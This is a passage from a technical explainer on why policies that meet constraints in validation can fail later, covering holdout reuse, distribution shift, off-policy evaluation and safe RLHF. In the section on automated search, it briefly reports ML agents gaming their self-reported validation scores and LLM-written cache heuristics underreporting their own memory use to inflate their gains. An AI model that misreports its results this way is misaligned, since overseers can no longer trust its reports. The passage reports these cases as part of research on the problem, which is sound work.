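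The guarantee is loose at the size of the delivery example. For one limit, 400 orders, terms no larger than one, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula gives a bound of 11.5 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 53,000 orders. The guarantee also covers only how well the validation result carries over to test data. The validation result itself is close to the limit only if some policy meets all the constraints with enough slack. The proof also assumes that the first player can always find a nearly perfect fit, which no one can guarantee for a neural network. A second version drops this assumption but requires the cost and the substitute constraints to be strongly convex.

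### Results on four real datasets

In their experiments, Cotter and colleagues used two simpler algorithms without guarantees. The first follows the scheme above, and the second applies the same split to the ordinary Lagrangian. They compared each with a one-dataset version that used all the data for both purposes.

Besides the business-matching task described earlier, they used three public datasets. On Communities and Crime, a linear model predicted which communities have high crime rates, and its false alarm rate in each of eight groups of communities could not exceed its overall rate. On Adult, the income data mentioned earlier, a neural network's rate of positive predictions for each of four groups had to be at least 80% of its overall rate. On COMPAS, a neural network predicted reoffending, and its rate of positive predictions among actual reoffenders in each of four groups could exceed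 the overall rate only by a limited amount.

The table gives the worst constraint value on test data, in percentage points, and the test error rate, each averaged over 100 runs. A negative constraint value means that even the worst constraint had slack.

| Dataset | Algorithm | Worst constraint value, one dataset | Worst constraint value, two datasets | Error, one dataset | Error, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
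| Communities and Crime | First | +2.2 | −0.8 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Communities and Crime | Second | +0.1 | −1.2 | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| Business Entity Resolution | First | +7.3 | +7.2 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Business Entity Resolution | Second | +4.2 | +4.1 | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Adult | First | +1.1 | +0.5 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Adult | Second | +1.3 | +0.8 | 15.6% | 16.5% |
| COMPAS | First | +3.8 | +0.4 | 35.3% | 37.8% |
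| COMPAS | Second | +2.9 | +0.6 | 34.9% | 37.8% |

Splitting the data reduced the violation with both algorithms on three of the four datasets. It did so by improving generalisation, which is clearest on COMPAS. There, the one-dataset version of the first algorithm satisfied the constraint by half a point on its own data but violated it by 3.8 points on test data, a gap of 4.3 points. With the two-dataset version, the gap was 0.7 points. Splitting also raised the error rate by between 0.9 and 2.9 points on these three datasets, presumably in part because the parameters were fitted on only half the data.

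The split hardly helped on Business Entity Resolution, the business-matching task. With the second algorithm, it raised the error by 3.5 points. With the first, the two-dataset policy broke a limit by 4.0 points even on its validation half, so the problem was partly that training never met the limits. The difference from Communities and Crime more likely comes from the very small samples behind some of the country limits, since each group in Communities and Crime contains about half of the communities. The number of cases per limit does not explain it, because Communities and Crime had fewer.

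In a simulated task designed to provoke overfitting, the classifier had to find at least 97% of the positive cases. Splitting the data helped most for networks with 100 hidden units and least for linear models, which is consistent with the earlier argument about flexible models.

Once the validation half is used to set the multipliers, it is no longer unseen data. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that hyperparameters can overfit too and that their method reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

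### Can a holdout set be used again?

The calculations for 20 candidates, and the bound above, assume that the list of candidates is complete before the validation data are used. Developers usually work adaptively, looking at a result and then deciding what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how misleading the results can then be, using a dataset of pure noise. It had 10,000 training cases, 10,000 holdout cases and 10,000 attributes, none related to the label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time.

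The simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and was large enough in both the training and holdout data, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training data. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both datasets. The analyst had used the holdout data to choose the attributes, so the holdout score was misleading in the same way as the training score. Neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap, two common ways of reusing a sample, would have prevented this.

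Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst may ask for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, for example the share of late orders under a policy. Thresholdout then does the following:

1. It computes the average on the training data and on the holdout data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold T plus some random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
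3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The analyst can hardly fit a policy to the holdout, because most answers contain almost no information about the holdout. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout with T = 0.04 estimated the accuracy to within about 0.04. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided few of them reveal overfitting.

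A tolerance of four percentage points is of little use for checking a 95% limit. If a policy is 96% punctual on the training orders and 93% on the holdout, the difference is below the threshold, so the firm will usually receive the answer 96%. A smaller threshold needs far more data. With the constants in the theorem, answering 20 questions to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, requires about 113 million holdout orders. Dwork and colleagues do not intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment worked with parameters that the proof does not cover, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

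*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) derives confidence bounds for Thresholdout that can be calculated for a given holdout. These bounds depend on the threshold, T, and the amount of data. With T = 0.04 and 95% confidence, the bound on the error never falls below 18 points, however large the holdout is. Thresholdout also assumes that training and holdout cases are independent draws from one population, so it does not protect against changed conditions.

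Dwork and colleagues propose a second method, SparseValidate, which gives only yes-or-no answers and so is better suited to checking a limit. If a colleague guards the holdout, tells the developers only "fail" and stops at the first pass, the developers have no detail to react to, so their sequence of candidates is effectively fixed in advance. Twenty attempts are then no riskier than testing 20 candidates listed beforehand. In the example above, 20 such candidates still produced a lucky pass 99.5% of the time, so the firm also needs a stricter pass mark or more orders.

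### How limited adaptivity and group size affect parity

A recent theorem puts adaptivity and group size into one formula. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, consider the parity gap, which is the difference between two groups in the average decision they receive. They bound the average error when somebody measures this gap on the same data that shaped the model:

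$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert \text{true gap} - \text{measured gap} \rvert \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{p_0} + \frac{1}{p_1}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\kappa + \ln 2}{2n}}.$$

The two groups' shares of the population are p₀ and p₁, and κ is an upper limit on how much information the chosen model contains about the sample. Choosing one of N models that existed before the sample was drawn contributes at most ln N to κ. When a developer makes several decisions, their contributions add up, and the bound also covers the choice of a version and the decision to stop. Zamani and colleagues warn that published validation scores and results by group also contribute to κ if later decisions can use them.

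For two equal groups, 3,200 cases and a choice among 20 models, the bound is 9.6 percentage points. If one group makes up 5% of the population, the bound is 51 points, which guarantees almost nothing. Lowering it to one point would take about 295,000 cases with equal groups and 8.2 million with a 5% group. The number of candidate models matters much less. Going from 20 models to 10,000 raises the bound for equal groups from 9.6 points to 15.7.

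These are upper bounds on the average error, and the actual error may be far smaller. The formula also assumes that the group shares are known exactly. It gives a sufficient condition for a parity measurement to carry over to the population, which is that κ stays small relative to the number of cases and neither group is too rare. The delivery firm's minimum service level is a different kind of constraint, but its regional averages have the same weakness when a region has few orders.

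### Searches that try thousands of policies

Language models have made candidates easy to produce. In automated heuristic design, a language model writes short programs, called heuristics, that solve planning problems such as routing. *EPOCH* (Gungordu, Tursucular and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The search runs each program on a fixed set of training problems, keeps or drops it based on its average score, and puts the best programs into the prompts for the next ones. At the end, it returns the program with the best average. EPOCH's own system writes eight programs per round. Every prompt depends on earlier scores, so the search is adaptive throughout.

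If the delivery firm ran such a search and all its 10,000 candidates were truly at 94%, the best would typically show 98% on 400 orders, provided the candidates were independent. But programs that descend from the same parents make similar decisions, so the effect would be smaller, by an amount that can't be calculated from the number of candidates alone.

Held-out results are mixed. *Algorithmic Prompt-Augmentation for Efficient LLM-Based Heuristic Design for A\* Search* (2026) used language models to evolve heuristics for re-sorting goods in a small storage bay. The search used only ten training problems, and the two best heuristics reached the optimum on them. On 30 further problems from the same generator, these heuristics stayed close to the optimum and solved some cases where the hand-designed optimal method failed. A small selection set therefore does not always lead to poor held-out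 results, at least when the score is an average and there is no constraint to violate.

Results on larger problems are harder to interpret. *MOSAIC* (2026) cites benchmarking by Sim, Renau and Hart, who found that heuristics written by language models generalise poorly beyond the kind of problem on which they evolved. In the tests by Gungordu and colleagues, the best heuristic from an earlier system, ReEvo, produced round trips 10.6% longer than the optimum for 20 cities and 16.6% longer for 200. But the excess also grew, from 17.6% to 26.1%, for the old rule of always going to the nearest unvisited city, which nobody had selected on any data. Larger problems are harder for such rules, so the decline by itself is not evidence of a selection effect.

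AI agents that do machine-learning research provide more direct evidence. They typically train dozens of models for a task, compare them on validation data and submit one. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports earlier experiments by Toledo and colleagues on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from machine-learning competitions. In those experiments, choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the difference to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to the use of the same validation data both to guide the search and to choose the submission.

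The figure probably overstates the harm. Picking the best of many submissions by test score also favors those that were lucky on the test data. Some of the 9 to 13 points would exist even if the validation data were fresh, because the same submission rarely scores best on two noisy measurements.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tried to close this gap with strict written rules for validation and with a fixed validation split that the surrounding software prepared, but the experiments were too small for strong conclusions. The paper offers the untested hypothesis that the gap grows with the number of different ways the agent validates its models, not with the number of submissions. This is plausible, since a model that the agent happened to check leniently will look better than one it checked strictly.

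It is also an open question why repeated use of a validation set often does so little harm. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies an agent that trains a model, queries the same validation set, changes its training script and repeats. In principle, such an agent could tune its model to the particular validation cases. The title suggests that compression is the explanation. This idea goes back to the description-length argument of Dwork and colleagues, that a short description can hold little information about the chance features of one sample.

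Some systems test for safety during the search. In *InvEvolve* (2026), a language model writes inventory policies one after another, and the system replays each against a reference policy. A policy is certified as safe only if a lower confidence bound on its performance reaches a required level. If no new policy does better, the system keeps the best certified policy it already has. Because the language model sees the replay results of earlier candidates before it writes the next, a bound that is valid only for a single candidate fixed in advance would be too optimistic.

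A search also selects for measurement errors, which more validation data do not correct. In an early experiment for *Vulcan* (2025), a language model wrote 50 heuristics to decide which items a computer keeps in its cache, under a fixed memory budget. The simulator relied on each heuristic to report how much memory its own records used. All 50 underreported their use and exceeded the budget, and this extra memory accounted for part of their apparent gains of 3% to 5.1% over a first-in, first-out rule. A fresh sample would have shown the same gains, because the heuristics themselves produced the false memory figures.

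## How changed conditions push a policy past a limit it used to meet

A firm may validate its policy in spring and use it in autumn, when people order different things from different places. Such a distribution shift can change the policy's true constraint value even if the policy stays the same. Neither a larger validation set nor a fresh sample from that spring reveals the change.

### How much change slack can absorb

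Suppose a policy has a true service level of S on a region's usual orders. A new housing estate then opens, and the policy delivers a smaller share of its orders on time, S<sub>new</sub>. If the estate accounts for a share ε of all orders and does not slow down the others, the region's service level becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,S + \varepsilon\,S_{\text{new}}.$$

With S = 95% and S<sub>new</sub> = 90%, an estate with 1% of the orders brings the region down to 94.95%. A policy that sits exactly at its limit fails for any positive ε, however small. A policy with slack stays within a limit L as long as

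$$\varepsilon \le \frac{S-L}{S-S_{\text{new}}}.$$

At 96% instead of 95%, the same policy would tolerate the estate until it made up one sixth of all orders.

If a policy meets its limit with no slack, any shift in the wrong direction breaks the limit, and a larger shift does more harm. If the new estate is next to the depot, the service level rises. But a firm with eight binding limits passes only if no region becomes harder to serve, and many changes, such as moving a depot across the city, make some regions easier to serve and others harder.

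### A change in the mix of customers

An overall service level can fall even if every group of customers gets the same service as before. Let w<sub>g</sub> be group g's share of the orders and s<sub>g</sub> its service level, with a prime for the values after the change. The overall service level is the sum of w<sub>g</sub>s<sub>g</sub>, and its change splits into two parts:

$$S' - S = \underbrace{\sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,s_g}_{\text{change in the mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_g w'_g\,(s'_g - s_g)}_{\text{change within groups}}.$$

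Suppose a region consists of a town, where 96% of orders arrive on time, and villages, where 86% do. If the town places 90% of the orders, the region's on-time rate is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 86% = 95%. If the villages' share then doubles to 20%, the region's rate falls to 94%, even though service gets no worse in either the town or the villages.

The two parts can also offset each other. If the town had improved to 97% while the villages declined to 84%, the region would be at 94.4%. The change in mix would have lowered the regional figure by 1.0 point, and the changes within groups would have raised it by 0.4. A firm that looked only at the total would see a drop of 0.6 points and miss the decline in the villages.

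The split depends on whether the formula values the change in mix at the old service levels, as it does here, or at the new ones. With the new levels, the same example gives −1.3 points for the mix and +0.7 points for changes within groups, so the firm should choose one version before it looks at the results. The split also depends on how finely the firm divides its customers. The villages' decline from 86% to 84% could itself be a change in mix if more of their orders now come from remote farms.

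A change in the mix of customers can push a policy past its limit only if service levels differ between groups. A policy with only an overall limit tends to create such differences because it favours addresses that are easy to serve, which makes it sensitive to changes in the mix. Separate limits for each region protect the firm against customers shifting between regions, but not against changes in the mix within a region.

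### How congestion magnifies small shifts

In the examples so far, one order's delay does not affect the next. When orders share a van, a sorting machine or a driver, each extra order can delay the ones behind it.

The simplest model is a queue with one server that handles jobs in order of arrival. Jobs arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and the server can complete an average of μ per hour, with exponentially distributed service times. Once the queue has settled down, the probability that a job takes longer than t hours, including its wait, is

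$$P(T > t) = e^{-(\mu-\lambda)t}.$$

With μ = 10 and λ = 7, about 5% of jobs take more than an hour, so the system just meets a promise to finish 95% of jobs within an hour. The table shows what happens as the arrival rate changes.

| Change in arrivals | Arrivals per hour | Jobs that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | 6.30 | 2.5% |
| None | 7.00 | 5.0% |
| +5% | 7.35 | 7.1% |
| +10% | 7.70 | 10.0% |
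| +20% | 8.40 | 20.2% |
| +30% | 9.10 | 40.7% |

A ten percent increase in arrivals doubles the share of late jobs, and another ten percent doubles it again. In the formula, this share depends only on the spare capacity, μ − λ, which starts at three jobs per hour. The first increase adds 0.7 jobs per hour, which uses almost a quarter of that capacity. A server that becomes 7% slower has the same effect as this first increase.

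To keep its promise with 10% more arrivals, the firm would need a server that handles about 10.7 jobs an hour. At the usual load, this server would finish 97.5% of jobs on time, 2.5 points more than the firm promised. Most cost-minimising policies would leave far less slack than that.

A policy can break the limit when arrivals vary from day to day, even if their average stays the same. If half of the days have 10% more arrivals than usual and half have 10% fewer, and the queue settles each day at the level for that day's arrival rate, about 6.6% of jobs take over an hour. This happens because the busy days add more late jobs than the quiet days remove. A policy validated in a few steady weeks would then fail in a season when arrivals vary this much.

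### Linear policies that met every training case

Some policies satisfy their constraints in every training case and still break them when conditions change. Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson (2026) give a small example in *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making*, in which a policy receives a number θ and sets x to 0 or 1. The objective rewards x = 1, but the constraint is θ + x ≤ 2, so x = 1 is allowed only when θ is at most 1.

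All ten training values of θ lie between 0 and 1, so always choosing x = 1 is the best policy on the training data and never breaks the constraint there. In the shifted test data, four of the ten values lie between 1.02 and 1.25. The policy still chooses x = 1 for these four and breaks the constraint each time, because the training data had no cases where x = 0 was the better choice.

Their remedy is distributionally robust optimisation. It requires the constraint to hold for every distribution close to the training sample, not only for the sample itself. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a radius ρ and a permitted failure probability ε, each constraint must satisfy

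$$\inf_{Q:\; d_W(Q,\hat P)\,\le\,\rho} Q(\text{constraint holds}) \ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

where P̂ is the training sample. In the small example, several training values are just below 1, so moving them slightly would put them above it. The robust policy therefore switches to x = 0 before θ reaches 1, and gives up some reward on values where x = 1 was still allowed.

Three linear policies were compared on two larger problems. The first imitates the optimal decisions for each training case, the second must satisfy the constraints in every training case, and the third is the robust version.

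In the power problem, the policy decides a day ahead which of three generators to run each hour. The most expensive generator is needed only when demand exceeds 0.75 units, which happened in a few hours of the 30 training days. In the staffing problem, the policy assigns 40 employees to 20 shifts. Demand averaged 40% of its peak in the 100 training scenarios and 77.5% in the shifted test. The costs in the table include a penalty for shortages.

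| Problem | Test conditions | Measure | Imitation | Constraints met in training | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Same | Unmet demand over 30 days | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Power | Shifted | Unmet demand over 30 days | 4.85 | 1.99 | 0.59 |
| Power | Same | Total cost | $5,093 | $5,683 | $6,709 |
| Power | Shifted | Total cost | $11,023 | $9,201 | $8,726 |
| Staffing | Same | Unfilled places per scenario | 4.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
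| Staffing | Shifted | Unfilled places per scenario | 55.4 | 25.8 | 10.5 |
| Staffing | Same | Total cost | $3,089 | $1,017 | $1,310 |
| Staffing | Shifted | Total cost | $28,457 | $14,018 | $6,686 |

The policy that met its constraints in training almost always met them on new cases too when conditions stayed the same, so the shift caused its failures. The robust policy had far smaller shortages after the shift, but it still had some. When conditions stayed the same, it cost 18% more than the second policy in the power problem and 29% more in the staffing problem.

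The robust policy's guarantee did not cover the shifted staffing test, because its radius was 0.011 and the average distance between the training and shifted forecasts was 0.376 per shift. The policy still helped because it assigned more staff overall. Pourahmadi and colleagues chose among candidate radii by their cost on validation data, but they had scaled those candidates by the distance to the shifted test data, which a firm would not have in advance.

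Adding training data helped less than making the policy robust. With 500 staffing scenarios instead of 50, the second policy's cost on the shifted test fell from $16,913 to $9,641, but this was still 65% more than the robust policy's cost with the same 500 scenarios. The extra scenarios included larger forecast errors, so the policy had to keep more staff in reserve to meet the constraints in all of them. This reserve also helped when demand rose, even though the extra scenarios contained no information about the higher demand.

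### Refugee assignment from one year to the next

Those shifts were artificial and large. Freund, Lykouris and colleagues (2023), in *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment*, studied a real change from one year to the next. A resettlement agency assigns refugees to locations as they arrive, without knowing who will come later. The aim is to maximise employment while keeping each group's average employment probability at or above a minimum. The paper defines groups by age or education in the Netherlands and by country of origin in the United States.

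Their basic algorithm uses multipliers like the fines in the delivery example. Each location j has a price μ<sub>j</sub> for its scarce places, and each group g has a multiplier λ<sub>g</sub> that rises when the group would otherwise miss its minimum. If w<sub>j</sub> is the predicted probability that a refugee finds work in location j, the algorithm chooses the location with the highest value of

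$$(1+\lambda_g)\,w_j - \mu_j.$$

The right prices and multipliers depend on who is expected to arrive. Freund and colleagues set them using data on 2015 arrivals, then applied them to the 2016 arrivals in their actual order, with 1,543 cases in the Netherlands and 1,175 in the United States. The only 2016 data the algorithm had in advance were the total number of cases and the capacity of each location.

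In the Netherlands, the algorithm achieved 94% to 96% of the employment that the best assignment in hindsight would have produced. In simulated years drawn at random from the 2016 arrivals, it had achieved 96% to 98%. The decline was larger in the United States, from 98–99% to 91–92%. The result for a version without group minimums fell just as much there, from 99% to 92%, so the minimums did not cause the decline. Arrival patterns also varied more from quarter to quarter in the United States.

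These percentages measure the objective, so they show that the prices became outdated but not how many groups missed their minimum. In the simulated years, where conditions did not change from year to year, the group furthest below its minimum still reached at least 91% of it on average in the Dutch settings. Small American groups did worse under the basic algorithm. A second algorithm holds one place at each location as slack until the arrivals are known, and gives refugees their best available location when their group is at risk of missing its minimum. With it, the corresponding figure in the United States was at least 92%, and total employment was at most about one percentage point lower than with the basic algorithm.

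Some refugees in 2016 came from countries that did not appear in 2015, so there were no data for setting those countries' multipliers. In the year-to-year test, Freund and colleagues sent these refugees to the location with free places where their employment prospects were best. This is sensible for a few people. For a large new group, they suggest simulating its arrivals in advance, which requires knowing that the group is coming.

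### Why records of an old policy do not represent a new one

Some distribution shifts come from the policy itself. Suppose the firm's old dispatcher sent vans out half full, while the new policy waits until they are full. By late afternoon, the depot is full of parcels, which rarely happened under the old dispatcher. The policy's earlier decisions have changed the situations it has to handle, even though the customers are the same.

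Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) point out in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* that developers can't test a policy for sequential decisions the way they can test a classifier, by running it on old cases and counting its mistakes. Once the new policy makes a different decision from the recorded one, the events recorded afterwards are no longer what would have followed. Developers have to estimate the new policy's constraint value from data that another policy produced, which is called off-policy evaluation.

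One method, importance weighting, gives more weight to recorded days that the new policy would have been likely to produce. If G<sub>i</sub> is the constraint cost on day i, such as the number of late orders, the estimate is

$$\hat G(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_{it}\mid x_{it})}{\pi_D(a_{it}\mid x_{it})}\right) G_i.$$

Here π is the new policy, π<sub>D</sub> the old one, x<sub>it</sub> the situation at step t and a<sub>it</sub> the action the old policy took. The estimate is right on average if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

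Importance sampling becomes unreliable over many steps because it multiplies the ratios from each step. Suppose the old policy chose between two options at random ten times a day, and the new policy always makes a definite choice. On average, only one recorded day in 1,024 will match the new policy at every step. Out of 5,000 recorded days, about five determine the whole estimate, and the rest get zero weight. If the old policy never took an action that the new policy always takes, no recorded day will match.

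Direct methods use regression instead, which reduces the variance but can introduce bias. The method of Le and colleagues, fitted Q evaluation, learns a function Q(x, a) that predicts the total future constraint cost of taking action a in situation x and following the new policy afterwards:

1. Start with an arbitrary function Q.
2. For each recorded step, add the observed constraint cost g to the current prediction for the next situation, using the action that the new policy would take there. The target is g + γQ(x′, π(x′)), where x′ is the next situation and γ is a number just below one that reduces the weight of later costs.
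3. Fit a new function Q to these targets by regression.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times, then average the predictions over the situations in which a day can start.

This uses every recorded step, even those from days that do not match the new policy as a whole. A third approach, doubly robust estimation, combines a direct method with importance weights.

### Where off-policy estimates fail

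Le and colleagues prove a bound on the error of fitted Q evaluation. After enough rounds, it is approximately

$$\frac{\gamma^{1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\,\sqrt{\beta}\,(2d+\epsilon).$$

More data reduces ε but not d, because d measures how badly the chosen type of regression function can fit the targets even with unlimited data. The concentration coefficient β measures how much more often some sequence of policies could reach a combination of situation and action than that combination appears in the data. It is moderate if the old policy tried every action reasonably often and chance strongly influences what happens next.

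Otherwise β can be enormous. The standard example is a combination lock, which opens only after one exact sequence of actions. Records of random attempts rarely contain the full sequence, so the amount of data needed grows exponentially with its length. A delivery firm has the same problem on a smaller scale if its new policy makes a depot overflow and no recorded policy ever did.

The bound is looser for long sequences. Its first factor is about 30 for γ = 0.9 and almost 1,000 for γ = 0.99. Actual errors may be much smaller, but a firm with a 95% limit could not use this bound to verify a slack of one point.

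Off-policy methods also correct only for the change of policy, so records from May give an estimate for the new policy under May's conditions. The training algorithm of Le and colleagues uses estimates from one dataset both to adjust the multipliers and to check the constraints, so the selection effect described earlier can occur here too.

The constraints held in both experiments. In the first, an agent crossed a frozen lake on an eight-by-eight grid, and its probability of falling into a hole had to be at most 10%. The data came from 5,000 trips by a deliberately imperfect policy that broke this limit. The learned policy met the limit in every test during training.

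The second experiment used a simulated racing car with limits on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane. Both limits were 75% of the values for a policy trained without constraints. The algorithm used about 1,500 recorded drives to learn a policy that met both limits, although its first few versions braked too much. Fitted Q evaluation estimated the constraint cost far more accurately than three other methods in this experiment, and about as accurately as the best of them on the frozen lake. Both experiments tested the new policy in the same simulator that had produced the data, so the only shift came from the policy itself.

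### Policies learned from records of 26 simulated tasks

A larger comparison had less favourable results. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight offline reinforcement learning methods. These methods train a policy through rewards for its actions, but they use only recorded data and don't let the policy act during training. The comparison covered 26 tasks with simulated robots and cars, and each task had a limit on the average safety cost per episode. Each method had three training runs per task and 20 test episodes per run.

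Only two methods, FISOR and the new method FOCAL, stayed within the limit on all 26 tasks. Simple imitation of the recorded behaviour exceeded the limit on every task, unsurprisingly, since the records included unsafe behaviour. COptiDICE exceeded it on 24 tasks, often several times over, even though it explicitly imposes a limit on the expected cost.

FISOR and FOCAL are designed to meet a stricter standard than the limit used in the test. They estimate which situations allow the policy to avoid all future violations, and train it to maximize reward only in those. In other situations, they train it to reduce violations. Depending on the group of tasks, FISOR's average cost was 10% to 39% of the limit and FOCAL's was 17% to 70%. This margin could keep a policy within the limit despite errors in the learned estimates. But the results are averages over three runs. On one driving task, FOCAL's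 cost averaged 65% of the limit with a standard deviation of 110%, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit.

A policy can also meet a limit by doing very little. A method called CPQ stayed within the limit on all nine road-traffic tasks, but its average reward was lower than that of the worst recorded episode.

### Tests in new environments

With a simulator, developers can run a policy to measure its constraint cost instead of estimating it from records. That cost may still differ between training and evaluation, even if the simulated conditions stay the same. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested eight constrained reinforcement learning algorithms on problems such as inventory management, power generation and maintenance scheduling. The permitted cost was 25, and they called a gap significant if the cost in the last round of training and the cost in evaluation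 differed by more than 100 and by more than 30%.

At least one algorithm had a significant cost gap in six of the eight case studies. Five of those six involved no random events, so a change in outside conditions cannot explain their gaps. One possible cause is that many such algorithms act more randomly in training than in evaluation, which leads the policy into different situations. Not all the gaps are failures, because the criterion also counts those where the cost was lower in evaluation. Still, even the most reliable algorithm met the cost limit in only five environments, and two algorithms met it in only one.

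Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how quickly they absorb food, but the policies cannot observe these traits. Kwon and colleagues trained eight algorithms on one set of patients and tested the resulting policies on others, for three combinations of diabetes type and therapy and three age groups. With every type of algorithm, policies that met their safety constraints on the training patients frequently broke them on the new ones.

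Unseen patients may come from the same population as the training patients. If a policy learns from only a few patients and others in that population respond differently, part of the failure is ordinary sampling error, because many simulated hours with one patient are not independent cases. To separate this error from a real shift, the evaluation needs to include other patients from the training population.

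*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) assumes that the training and test environments are drawn from the same distribution. The policy adapts to the test environment by acting in it, and every version used there must meet the constraint, including the first. This is much stricter than requiring a good final result, and it suits medical uses, where nobody can try unsafe doses to find a safe one. However, the assumption does not cover test environments of a kind that the distribution never produces.

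Kwon and colleagues add a shield, a program that checks the policy's recommendations before the patient receives them. It pairs the most likely insulin doses under the policy with every meal option and predicts the patient's blood glucose for each pair. The prediction model adapts to a new patient using that patient's recent data, without retraining the policy. The shield then makes pairs with dangerous predicted glucose levels less likely to be recommended. With two of the stronger algorithms, it increased the time patients spent in the healthy glucose range by 13% to 14%.

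Blood glucose is clinically unsafe below 70 milligrams per decilitre, but the shield sets its lower limit at 80 because its predictions may be wrong. Below 60, it blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates without relying on predictions. Between 60 and 80, it leaves the decision to the policy, because small measurement errors in that range had caused repeated and unnecessary corrections. The shield penalises risky recommendations but does not rule them out, so a patient whose glucose the model predicts badly can still receive one.

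## Measuring a constraint group by group

A policy can meet an overall limit and still serve customers in one region poorly. This can happen without noise, selection or any change in conditions, and a test of the overall service level will not detect it, however many orders the firm collects.

### How an average limit moves lateness to the dearest region

Suppose the delivery firm's eight regions place equal numbers of orders. In seven of them, keeping the late share at ℓ costs 4 + 0.02/ℓ pounds per order, as in the earlier example. The eighth is mountainous, and punctuality costs nine times as much there, so its formula is 4 + 0.18/ℓ. The firm requires only that 95% of all orders arrive on time. If a<sub>k</sub> stands for region k's 0.02 or 0.18, minimising the Lagrangian gives

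$$\frac{a_k}{\ell_k^2} = \lambda, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ell_k = \sqrt{a_k/\lambda}.$$

The multiplier λ is the same everywhere because there is only one limit. The late share in the mountains is therefore three times as high as elsewhere, at 12% (a service level of 88%) compared with 4% in each of the other seven regions, for an average of 5%. The average order costs about £4.63, compared with £4.80 if every region had to reach a 95% service level. The policy would meet its limit on both validation and test data, and the constraint gap would be close to zero.

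Stock planners sometimes want to meet a target on average without meeting it for every part. *Easy Quantification of Improved Spare Parts Inventory Policies* describes reaching an average target cheaply by stocking many of the cheap parts and few of the expensive ones. Sleptchenko and colleagues (2002) recommend the same approach because it keeps a system available just as often for less money. Their customer cares about the whole system, so a surplus of one part can fairly offset a shortage of another. This reasoning doesn't carry over to deliveries to different customers, since punctual deliveries in the city don't help a customer in the mountains.

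### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

Safety training for language models has the same problem. In Safe RLHF, a common method, one model scores how helpful an answer is and another scores how harmful it is, with positive harm scores for unsafe answers. Training maximises average helpfulness while keeping the average harm score at or below zero. If a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and +5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second answer is unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

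Their own method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a very safe answer cannot offset an unsafe one. The table shows their results for two small models. A separate model, GPT-4, also judged safety, partly on other prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | +6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
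| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | +7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

After Safe RLHF, the Llama model was well within the limit on average, yet 23% of its answers were unsafe. RePO reduced that to under 9% without making the model less helpful. The GPT-4 column is the more independent check, because the scores in the other two columns come from the same cost model used in training. GPT-4 rated far fewer answers as safe but ranked the methods in the same order.

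Peng and colleagues also started from a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer. The model already met the limit with room to spare, so training would not raise the limit's multiplier.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher than a reference model's at every quantile: at the median, at the worst 5% and everywhere else. In practice, the method requires only that the improvements, added up over the quantiles, reach a set amount. This sum ignores quantiles where the new model is worse, so a model could meet the constraint by improving a lot on harmless answers while its most harmful answers get worse. Developers can reduce this risk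 by giving the high-cost quantiles more weight. In the paper's experiments, the method's answers were less harmful than those of Safe RLHF, including on a test set from a different source.

The delivery firm's constraint avoids this problem within a region, because each order counts as either on time or late. If the firm limited the average delay in minutes instead, parcels that came hours early could offset others that came hours late.

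### Service measures that disagree about the same policy

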